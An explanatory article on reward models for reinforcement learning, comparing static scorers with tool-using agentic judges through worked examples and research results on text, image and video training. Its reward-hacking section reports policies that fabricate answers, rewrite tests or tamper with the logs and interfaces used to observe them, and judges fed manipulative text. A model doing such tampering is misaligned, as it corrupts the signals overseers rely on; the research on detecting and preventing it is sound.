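# Agentic reward models that check outputs with tools, compared with static reward models

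## What a reward model does and what tools add

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring ones more likely. For models that generate text, images, video or actions on a computer, the score often comes from a second model, the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the release of ChatGPT with making the approach widely known. Reward models of that period learned from people's choices between pairs of answers.

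A static reward model reads an output once and returns a score. An agentic reward model checks the output before scoring it, for example by running code, searching the web, enlarging part of an image or operating a live computer. Gathering this extra evidence takes time and money, and whether it makes the score more reliable depends on the task and on how strongly training optimizes against the score.

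### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which can be a one-line answer or a long session of clicks and keystrokes. At each step of training, the policy produces rollouts for a batch of tasks, the reward model scores each rollout, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the general form that Lambert gives, the optimizer takes the direction of weight change that makes a rollout more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good the rollout was. The rollout becomes more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The next step uses the updated policy.

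Most recipes also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the starting model and the current policy assign to the same text.

For some tasks, a fixed rule can supply the reward, which is then called a verifiable reward. In a typical case from *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the reward is +1 if the answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. No such rule exists for the tone of a reply or the quality of a video, so developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs, which are pairs of outputs where a person or another model has picked the one they prefer.

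The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability that the chosen output beats the rejected one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 3 and the rejected one 1. The difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores and adding 10 to both would not change it. In practice, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last word into one number.

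Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, suits scores of this kind because it too works by comparison. The policy produces several rollouts for the same task, and each receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one problem, giving 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest, and only the first answer is right. If it judges all four correctly, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the reward model also accepts the second answer by mistake, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the right one, whose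 advantage has fallen by over a third. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reward model accepts, therefore matters a great deal in training.

These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one less than that number gives +1.5 and −0.5 in the first case, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice affects the estimate. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

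A reward model is also useful when the policy isn't being trained. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N outputs and the user keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

### Reasoning, evidence and changing weights

Reward models differ in three properties that can vary separately, though descriptions often conflate them. One is the form of the verdict. A Bradley-Terry model returns only a number, while a language model acting as judge can write out its reasons before scoring. Written reasoning may reveal a calculation error, but a single-pass judge, which reasons in text without calling tools, still has only the output, the instructions and the knowledge in its weights.

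Another property is access to evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which the material given to a judge can be insufficient. The deciding fact may be the state of an outside system, as when an agent reports that it saved a file and the judge must check the disk to confirm it. Or the fact may be in a source the judge does not know, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. In both cases, the judge cannot settle the question by thinking more about the transcript. The survey also covers judges that examine one another's arguments without tools, so its scope is wider than agentic reward models, but it excludes systems that only repeat the same overall judgement and vote.

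Some tool-using judges are prompted judges, which are off-the-shelf models instructed to use tools. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier systems were prompted judges, and that few had learned when a tool was worth calling.

A reward model's own weights may also change while the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. That reward model adapts but gathers no outside evidence. Most agentic reward models call tools, but their weights stay frozen during policy training. When static models are compared with agentic ones, "static" therefore refers mainly to how a model gets its evidence. A frozen judge with a search engine can still change its verdict on an answer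 when the web changes, but a frozen model that reads only the answer cannot.

### From a check to a score

You and colleagues write the work of an agentic judge as a loop. The judge starts from a state s, which holds the output and the task, and repeats

action aₜ, chosen from sₜ → observation oₜ = Ω(aₜ) → new state sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

until it stops at step T and gives a verdict g(s_T). Here Ω stands for the tools, u for the way the judge takes in a result, and g for the final decision. Planning enters in the choice of action: the judge decides what needs checking and which tool can check it.

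*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Suppose a user adds that instruction to a request for a sentence about the sea, and the policy writes, "Waves roll in from the south and break on the sand." An agentic judge might proceed as follows.

1. It plans two checks, one for the forbidden letter and one for whether the sentence is about the sea.
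2. It writes a line of code, `answer.lower().count("u")`, and runs it.
3. The interpreter returns 1.
4. The judge may have been ready to accept a fluent sentence. It revises that view, since "south" breaks the rule.
5. It gives a low score.

The task is harder than it looks for a model without tools, because language models process text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. In the benchmark's mid-2025 list of top reward models and judges, the best overall averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions, and no other entry scored higher on those. Random choice gives 25%. The labels for which answers obeyed the instruction came from small checking programs, which a text-only judge cannot run.

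The code checks only the letter count. The judge still has to decide whether to count letters at all, and to assess the sentence's quality by reading it. The judge can also run the wrong check. If it counted the letters in the user's request instead of the answer, the result would be exact but irrelevant to the answer.

Larger systems differ in how freely they choose their checks. In some, a fixed rule sends mathematics to a code interpreter and factual claims to a search engine. Others search only when the existing evidence seems insufficient, or choose each check based on the previous result. A few act on the environment to produce new evidence, for instance by clicking through an application that the policy built. Among 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues classified by hand, code execution and search were the most common tools.

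### When outputs stop looking familiar

A learned reward model is most reliable on outputs similar to its training data. Each policy update changes the outputs that the reward model must score, and these can move away from that data, a problem called distribution shift. *DeepSeekMath* retrains its reward model because the old one may no longer suffice for the current policy.

The shift can also come from new tasks or environments, such as different questions, an unfamiliar program, or a robot in another kitchen, even if the policy has not changed. *RewardBench 2* reports a mild case, in which the policy's performance dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on one collection of prompts and the policy on another.

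Tools partly help with both kinds of shift. For example, a program that counts the u's in a sentence works just as well on unfamiliar sentences. But the judge still relies on a learned model to pick the check and interpret the result, and strange outputs can mislead that model. The right tool may also be missing in a new environment.

### Reward hacking

Shift becomes more dangerous when training itself pushes outputs toward it. Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward that comes from exploiting its errors, without the intended improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy that training uses. The proxy is cruder than the objective, so it gives the same score to outputs of very different quality. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same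 score, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training tends to favour it.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also scores well on new examples, because the flaw is in the reward model that scores them. His examples include long, confident but unhelpful answers and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score.

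A fixed reward model is vulnerable to exploitation because the policy is trained against it repeatedly. Rollouts in each batch vary randomly. If one has a feature that raises its score for a bad reason, it gets a positive advantage, and the update makes that feature more common. The next batch is scored with the same error. Over many updates, the policy moves towards outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the scores of such outputs.

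*Cooper* (2025) documents the pattern in mathematics. With a static reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Updating the reward model along with the policy kept the average reward near 0.5 and gave a final accuracy of 58.05%. Accuracy also improved steadily with a rule-based reward, so the drop came from that frozen learned reward model, not from reinforcement learning itself. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen reward model stopped constraining a video generator within a few hundred updates.

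Developers can respond without adding tools for gathering evidence. They can update the reward model, as *Cooper* does, though Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the preference reward model as the main signal and adds a separate language model that reads recent rollouts, identifies emerging exploits and lists them as behaviours to penalize. A judge then looks for those behaviours in later rollouts.

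Tool checks prevent some of the easiest exploits, since a confident tone does not change the result of a test. They also create new targets. Wang and colleagues list cases in which a policy rewrites the tests or tampers with the logs and interfaces used to observe it. A judge that reads web pages or files may also encounter text written to manipulate it. An agentic reward model is thus harder to fool about facts it can check independently, but it is only as trustworthy as the tools and sources that supply those facts.

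### What static models still offer

The clearest advantage of a static reward model is speed. *DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 answers for each of about 144,000 questions, so going through the questions once requires about nine million scores. A static model produces each score with one pass through its network. An agentic judge that made one tool call per answer would add about nine million calls, and many judges make several per answer.

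Jiang and colleagues measured how tool calls slow down a policy that uses them, and a tool-using judge faces the same kind of delay. In their web-search task, generating rollouts on eight high-end processors took 193 seconds when the whole batch waited for its slowest rollout, and 98 seconds when each rollout could proceed separately. Better engineering therefore shortens the delay, but each judgement still has to wait for its own tool results.

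Another advantage of some static models is that they are differentiable. The training software can compute how a small change in the output would alter the score (the gradient) and pass that information back to the generator. Su and colleagues work with differentiable video reward models that read the generator's compressed internal representation, which avoids the compute-heavy step of turning it into pixels. A web search or a mouse click usually provides no gradient. GRPO does not need one from the reward because it uses only the final scores, but it also learns less from each score.

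Tools do not guarantee better judgement. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three reasoning models that had no tools. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors, a judge trained to run code scored 83.7% and the best tool-free model scored 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, which uses answer pairs with objectively correct labels, the best tool-free model scored 67.7% and the best agentic judge 66.7%. The systems use different underlying models, so these gaps cannot be attributed to tools alone. Both benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of written answers, which are often hard to judge any better with outside evidence.

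### Three grades of evidence

Claims that one reward model is better than another rest on tests of unequal strength. The easiest test to run is counting how often the reward model picks the answer that people or programs have already marked as better in a benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually contain answers from other models, whereas in training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. If those outputs differ much from the benchmark answers, the accuracy figure can be misleading.

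Best-of-N gains are a better test, because the reward model has to pick useful outputs from a real policy. The test is still undemanding, because the policy never adapts to the reward model's mistakes. The strongest evidence comes from training a policy on the reward and then measuring its capabilities.

*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it chooses among finished answers better than it predicts how well it trains a policy. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with results from choosing the best of 16 answers. The paper also tested 17 reward models by training policies with them, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers barely helped when built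 from a different base model than the policy. The paper concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

A reward model's benchmark ranking can be a weak predictor even of best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, measured how closely benchmark rankings matched later results, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its own benchmark scored 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, while two earlier benchmarks scored below 0.15 on both.

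The success of training also needs to be measured independently of the reward model, such as with held-out problems that have known answers or the opinions of people who did not help build the reward model. The reward model's own score is not enough, because it also rises under reward hacking.

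## A frozen reward model used to train a video generator

When a static reward model fails on video, the videos look worse while their scores still rise. Su and colleagues studied such a failure with Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion weights. The generator starts from random noise and removes it over 40 steps. It works on latents, which are compressed grids of numbers that a separate decoder turns into frames after the last step. The reward model scores the latents directly, including those that still contain noise.

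### From preference pairs to a frozen score

The reward model takes internal features from the eighth block of the generator's network, condenses them into one vector and feeds that to a small network that outputs a score. Su and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on VideoDPO, a dataset with a preferred and a less-preferred video for each prompt. It picked the preferred video in 76.4% of pairs held back from training, more than versions built on shallower or deeper blocks. But even before anyone optimized against it, its scores on generated videos had a correlation of only 0.54 with measured image quality.

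They then froze the reward model and trained the generator to raise its score. Because the reward model is differentiable, they could backpropagate the score's gradient through the last denoising step to adjust the generator's weights.

Su and colleagues argue that this efficient route is easy to exploit. Latents are continuous, so tiny changes can move the score, whereas text changes by at least one token. The gradient passes from the reward model to the generator through only one denoising step and no decoder. The resulting faults are hard to notice because they develop in noisy latents that nobody decodes or inspects.

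### Training with and without real video

In one run, the generator was trained without any constraint to keep its output close to real footage. The reward model's score rose to about 0.95 out of 1 within about 20 updates. The decoded videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

Another run trained the generator on both the reward and its original task of removing noise from real videos, and the decline was slower.

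| Measure | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |
| Mean score of generated samples | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Mean score of real samples | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |

Dynamic degree, from the video benchmark VBench, is the percentage of test clips with noticeable motion. The number of moving clips fell from 49 to 20 out of 72. Subject consistency rose over the same period, but this was another result of the lost motion, since a still picture is perfectly consistent from frame to frame.

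The last two rows compare 256 generated samples with 256 real ones at the same noise level. At step 500, the generated samples scored 0.753 and the real ones 0.554. Generated samples already scored higher before training began, so this difference proves little by itself. The growth of the gap is stronger evidence, because it more than doubled, from 0.115 to 0.241, while motion and image quality declined. The generated samples had also clustered in the reward model's feature space. In a larger sample from a run with a fixed reward, only 1.3% of nearest-neighbour pairs matched a real sample with a generated one. Distribution shift explains the pattern. Training moved the outputs into a region where the reward model had no labelled examples, so its high scores there were extrapolations.

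Results with the anchor varied between runs. In a separate run, motion at step 500 was almost unchanged, but imaging quality had fallen to 60.01. In yet another, the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. The anchor prevented sudden collapse but did not make the frozen score a reliable target.

A frozen reward model can still work. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that Su and colleagues used as their baseline. Professional annotators labelled generated videos for motion quality alone, and the generator's training alternated between the reward learned from those labels and real footage. With a 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 model, dynamic degree on an internal test set rose from 22 to 68. In 2,250 comparisons, thirty raters preferred the results to those of three other training methods. The labelled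 videos came from a closely related Wan2.1 model of the same size, which may have limited the shift between the reward model's training data and the videos it had to score, but the experiments did not isolate that cause.

### The limits of more preference data

Researchers had described the general pattern well before these video experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), true quality first rose and then fell as optimization moved the policy further from its starting point. More preference data delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

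gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the permitted drift from the starting policy, measured as KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further drift adds risk but no gain. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

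The law fitted experiments on text that used a large reward model in place of human preferences, so its constants may not apply to video. It still suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind is an expensive defence. Another option is to collect cleaner labels. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes a system, SoliReward, that uses less noisy annotations to make its reward model harder to exploit.

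### Limiting drift

Developers can also restrain the policy with a KL penalty. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an image generator rewarded for the accuracy of written text in its pictures, as scored by a text-reading program. After 600 steps without the penalty, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but HPSv3, a human-preference score not used in training, had fallen from 9.70 to 8.11. With the penalty, HPSv3 rose to 9.89, but text accuracy reached only 0.86.

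GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of images, those that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also moves the reference point forward as the policy improves and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. Text accuracy reached 0.92 and HPSv3 stayed at 9.75, so most of the downside of regularization came from penalizing images unnecessarily.

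Using a tool to check one property accurately does not protect the properties that go unchecked. With the text-reading reward, training improved the lettering but made backgrounds blurred and noisy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hacking was typically worse with verifiable rewards than with human-preference rewards, with missing backgrounds and repetitive structures.

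The optimizer can be part of the problem. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it can magnify tiny differences between rewards. Suppose four images score 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81. Their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 1 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes one failed run to this amplification. The preference score kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160. Replacing individual scores with pairwise comparisons made training more stable. He and colleagues instead removed the division, which reduced hacking but did not end it.

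### Updating the reward model

Su and colleagues' own remedy, CoRe, updates the reward model as the generator changes. Its scoring network trains for ten steps on the generator's latest outputs, and then the generator trains for one step against the updated score. For each prompt, the reward model learns to rank a preferred real video above both a generated one and a poor real one. Without the poor real video, the model could use harmless quirks of the generator to separate real videos from generated ones, and its score would then measure realness instead of quality.

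The generator's target also changes. Its output only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt. The reward has no effect once the output reaches that score, which happened on 44% of updates. Another term keeps the output's features close to those of the real video, and the anchor from the earlier run remains.

After training, the video generator's total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92 on VBench and from 56.3 to 58.03 on its successor, VBench-2.0. Its average on six VBench quality measures rose from 81.38 to 84.05. Most of that gain came from motion. Dynamic degree rose to 86.72, while imaging quality fell to 64.40 and subject consistency to 92.89. Training took about two hours on four high-end processors.

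The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists two other runs with the same generator objective, which average 81.0 and 81.4 across the six measures, no better than the original model. The evaluation also relies on automatic benchmarks instead of human raters.

Updating the reward model alone was not enough. Without the matching target and the feature term, dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90 and then fell below 20, at step 450 or 750 depending on the learning rate. Much of CoRe's stability therefore comes from comparison with real footage. Like a tool result, the footage is evidence from outside the generated video. But developers gather it in advance, and the reward model cannot use it to check a new question about a particular output.

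Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied a similar idea to images. When generated images outscore reference images on average, the researchers treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrain the reward model to prefer the references. The resulting images won about 70% of human comparisons against images from ordinary training on the same preference reward. In Su and colleagues' video experiment, generated samples outscored real ones from the start, so this test would have indicated possible hacking before training began.

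### Faults that several rewards miss

Combining rewards is a simpler defence that works if one reward measures what another misses. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a video model that drifted towards static clips when it was trained with a single image-preference score. Adding a separate motion reward counteracted the drift.

The method fails when all the rewards miss the same fault. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on three rewards (a human-preference score, an object detector and a fine-tuned multimodal language model), and also on the preference score and detector together. Each single reward improved its own kind of measure but worsened others. The preference score led to oversaturated colours, while the detector and the language model led to plain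 scenes centred on the requested object. Combining the preference score with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours still looked unrealistic.

All four set-ups produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such errors. The preference score favoured the clean image in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The detector, which can detect a racket even when it is bent, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

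The remedy, ArtifactReward, needed no new network or tools. It used a frozen vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, to check whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question put to the model, using about 200 example images. With the refined question, the model identified the clean image in 80% of the pairs. In training, adding ArtifactReward to the preference score raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

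### A frozen general model with more specific questions

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) takes the same approach further in video. Its reward comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model whose weights stay frozen. For each caption, a language model lists the people, objects, actions and relations that should appear. It then writes yes-or-no questions about whether the video matches the caption, whether the motion is physically plausible and whether the picture is clear.

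The vision-language model generates target answers in advance, each a "yes" with a short explanation. During training, it receives ten frames of the generated video, and the reward increases with the probability it assigns to the target answer. For questions about physics and picture quality, it also receives ten frames of a real video that fits the caption. Gradients flow back through the last four denoising steps.

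All the compared methods trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 generator on the same data. The original model scored 52.99 on VBench-2.0. At each method's best checkpoint, the generator scored 49.62 with PickScore and 53.55 with VideoAlign, both learned scorers, and 55.38 with Diffusion-DRF. The methods differed more in how their scores changed during training. PickScore's worsened early, VideoAlign's rose and then declined, and only Diffusion-DRF's stayed above the original model's throughout the period compared.

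This stability depended on the questions as well as the general model. When the same frozen model answered only "Does this video match the prompt?", the best score was 53.70 and training was again unstable. Asking about only one of the three matters left the generator slightly worse than the original, asking about any two gave a small gain, and asking about all three gave the full gain. With the full set of questions, scores also rose with the size of the critic, from 53.10 at 1 billion parameters to 53.72 at 3 billion and 55.38 at 7 billion.

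Some robustness can therefore come from a capable general model and well-chosen questions, without any tool calls. Agentic reward models often use a stronger underlying model and more specific questions as well as tools, so any of these could explain why one beats a small trained scorer. Isolating the effect of the tools requires a comparison with a judge that uses the same model and questions but no tools.

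The improvement also depended on the real videos. Without them, the score was 53.15, and with videos from unrelated captions it was 53.06. Both are within normal run-to-run variation of the original model's 52.99. Without the explanations, the score was 53.30. Sixteen people judged whether Diffusion-DRF's videos or the original model's followed the prompt better. They preferred Diffusion-DRF's in 29% of judgements and the original's in 17%, and called the rest ties. No human study compared it with the learned scorers. Diffusion-DRF took 158 processor-hours to reach its best checkpoint, against 50 for VideoAlign, and training still collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

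## Sending each answer to suitable checks: RewardAgent and RLAR

A single answer can need several kinds of check. A program can count its words and a search engine can help verify its dates, but whether its tone is pleasant is a matter of preference. RewardAgent and RLAR both use a language model to decide which checks suit a task. An older system, Themis, trained the reward model itself to call tools.

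### Themis, an early tool-using reward model

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built Themis on a language model with 7 billion weights. Given a question and an answer, Themis first writes whether it needs a tool. If it does, it writes a tool call, reads the result, and can repeat this with another tool. It then writes a rationale, and an extra layer turns its internal state into a score. The seven tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and web search.

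The training loss has two parts:

total loss = ranking loss + language-modelling loss

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The language-modelling loss trains the model to reproduce recorded examples of tool calls, tool results and rationales, many written by GPT-4. Without the language-modelling loss, Themis would be an ordinary static reward model.

On 1,469 test pairs, Themis picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for a static reward model built on the same language model. The largest gain was on translation questions, from 33.7% to 90.9%. On web-search questions, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.9%.

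Some of these tests suited the tools unusually well. Themis scored 100% on weather questions, but the weather service it called had also supplied the test's correct answers. On 150 pairs from a general dataset about helpful and harmless replies, Themis scored 55%, little better than guessing, until it received further training on similar pairs.

Li and colleagues also altered tool results, for example from "sunny" to "raining", so that a right answer became wrong. Themis's verdicts mostly changed to match, which shows that its scores depended on the evidence. A false tool result would therefore produce a false reward. In a small PPO experiment that Li and colleagues describe as preliminary, human raters preferred the policy trained with Themis to one trained with a static reward model in all four subject areas tested.

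### How RewardAgent scores an answer

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept an existing static reward model and added checks around it. Their system, RewardAgent, computes

reward = λ × static score + Σ wᵢ × score from check i

The sum includes only the checks that a router selects for the instruction. The static score comes from ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues set λ and every wᵢ to 1, so the final step, which they call the judger, just adds the scores.

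Suppose a user asks, "Who first climbed Mount Everest, and when? Use at most 25 words and no commas." The policy produces two answers:

- "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit on 29 May 1953."
- "After weeks of climbing, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay stood triumphantly on the summit in May 1954."

The router is a language model that reads the instruction and a short description of each available check. Here it should select both the factuality check and the instruction check.

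The factuality check compares the two answers instead of verifying every claim in each. A language model finds the main contradiction, here the year, and turns it into a query about the date of the first ascent. The evidence comes from either a search engine or the model's own knowledge, and the model uses it to score both answers for accuracy. Comparing answers saves searches, but if both had given 1954, the check would have found no contradiction to investigate.

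For the instruction check, a language model extracts the two constraints and writes a short Python program for each. One program tests `len(response.split()) <= 25` and the other tests `"," not in response`. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code. Each program returns 1 or 0, and the check's score is the average of these values. The first answer satisfies both constraints, but the second contains a comma.

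With invented but plausible scores, the judger might add up the following:

| Part of the reward | Answer with 1953 | Answer with 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's preference score | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Factuality | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Constraints satisfied | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.6 |

ArmoRM scores the livelier answer higher, but the checks outweigh that difference. If the router left out the factuality check, however, the wrong answer would win by 1.4 to 1.3.

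The result also depends on the scales of the scores. If ArmoRM's scores were three times as large, at 0.9 and 2.7, the wrong answer would win by 3.4 to 2.8 even though every check had worked. A hybrid score therefore needs weights that reflect how widely each part varies. Peng and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt the weights to the instruction.

### What RewardAgent gained

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat questions in RM-Bench, the knowledge questions in JudgeBench and a new benchmark, IFBench. Each of IFBench's 444 pairs has an answer that obeys every constraint and an answer that breaks at least one. With GPT-4o mini as its language model, RewardAgent averaged 72.5%. Used alone, ArmoRM averaged 56.5% and GPT-4o mini 45.9%. The best of the other static reward models averaged 59.2%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model without tools, reached 69.1%. Peng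 and colleagues call RewardAgent's result far from perfect.

The version that scored 72.5% drew its factual evidence from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge instead of a search engine, so its only outside tool was the Python interpreter. When the evidence came from Google searches, accuracy fell from 73.1% to about 72% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 60.7% on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or unreliable search results may have caused the drop.

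Another experiment helps to separate the effect of tools from that of better questions by replacing each multi-step check with a single score from the same language model. Replacing the factuality check lowered RM-Bench accuracy from 73.1% to 54.0%. Since this check used no search, its advantage came from breaking the judgement into steps, much as specific questions improved the frozen video judge in Diffusion-DRF. Replacing the instruction check lowered IFBench accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%. Running code probably explains much of that difference, although the check also benefits from listing the constraints separately.

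RewardAgent also did better than ArmoRM in best-of-N tests with 32 answers per question. The tests covered trivia questions and two sets of tasks with detailed instructions, and the result held for answers from both Llama 3 8B and the stronger GPT-4o.

The training experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the better answer in each of a fixed set of pairs. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions. A reward model then picked the best and worst answers to each instruction to form a training pair. RewardAgent used small open models here instead of GPT-4o mini.

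| Test | Before DPO | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM | Pairs chosen by RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's preference pairs made the policy worse at trivia, while training on RewardAgent's kept it roughly level. RewardAgent's advantage was smaller and less consistent when the pairs came from other models' answers, and ArmoRM's pairs then gave better results on TruthfulQA and CELLO. DPO on fixed pairs, like best-of-N, is an easier test of a reward model than GRPO.

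### Writing a check once

Scoring the two Everest answers takes about eight language-model calls: one to route the instruction, four to check the facts, one to extract the constraints and two to write the programs. The routing, constraints and programs depend only on the instruction, so a training run could save them and reuse them for other answers to it. The factual comparison must run again whenever the answers change.

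*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same research group, used this division too. It generated checking programs for about 22,000 instructions before training. During GRPO, the programs checked length, format and keywords in all 16 rollouts for an instruction, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged each rollout against the constraints on style and content.

Training with both kinds of check raised the open model Tülu 3 SFT from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. It reached 81.7% when QwQ judged every constraint without code checks. Code checks alone raised it to 74.7% but lowered its score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, from 63% to 59%. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed judgement, so a code-only reward left most constraints unchecked.

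Scoring a batch of 512 rollouts took about 180 seconds, or 80% of each training step, because QwQ wrote long explanations with its fresh judgements. A smaller judge trained on QwQ's verdicts cut this to 120 seconds and needed one processor instead of eight, but the policy scored 80.0% on IFEval.

Programs can also replace a judge across a whole dataset. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 scoring programs for each dataset and kept fewer than 20 that did well on a small labelled sample. The programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They matched a language-model judge with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast.

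The method also rescales every program's scores to run from 0 to 1, so that mismatched scales can be compared. It lets a program abstain when the difference is small, and learns how much weight to give each program. When the programs disagree or are uncertain, the system can pass the case to a language model.

Reusable programs are less convincing when they measure quality indirectly. One of Huang and colleagues' example programs scores coherence partly by whether different parts of an answer use similar words. A policy in training might learn to repeat words to raise that score. A program that counts commas is harder to exploit this way because it measures the requirement directly.

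### How RLAR builds its library

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends reuse from programs to whole reward models. It starts with a library containing one general-purpose static reward model. For each training task, an agent powered by GPT-5 checks whether the library already has a suitable scoring tool. If so, the agent selects it; otherwise, it creates a new one in one of two ways.

For tasks such as translation or conversation, the agent searches online model collections for a specialized reward model. It reads the documentation, downloads a model of up to about 10 billion weights and writes code that lets RLAR call it. For mathematics and programming, the agent lists several possible checks and writes a Python program for the best one. The program might compare the final number with a reference answer or run the policy's code on test cases. After some basic checks, the new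 tool joins the library and can score later rollouts.

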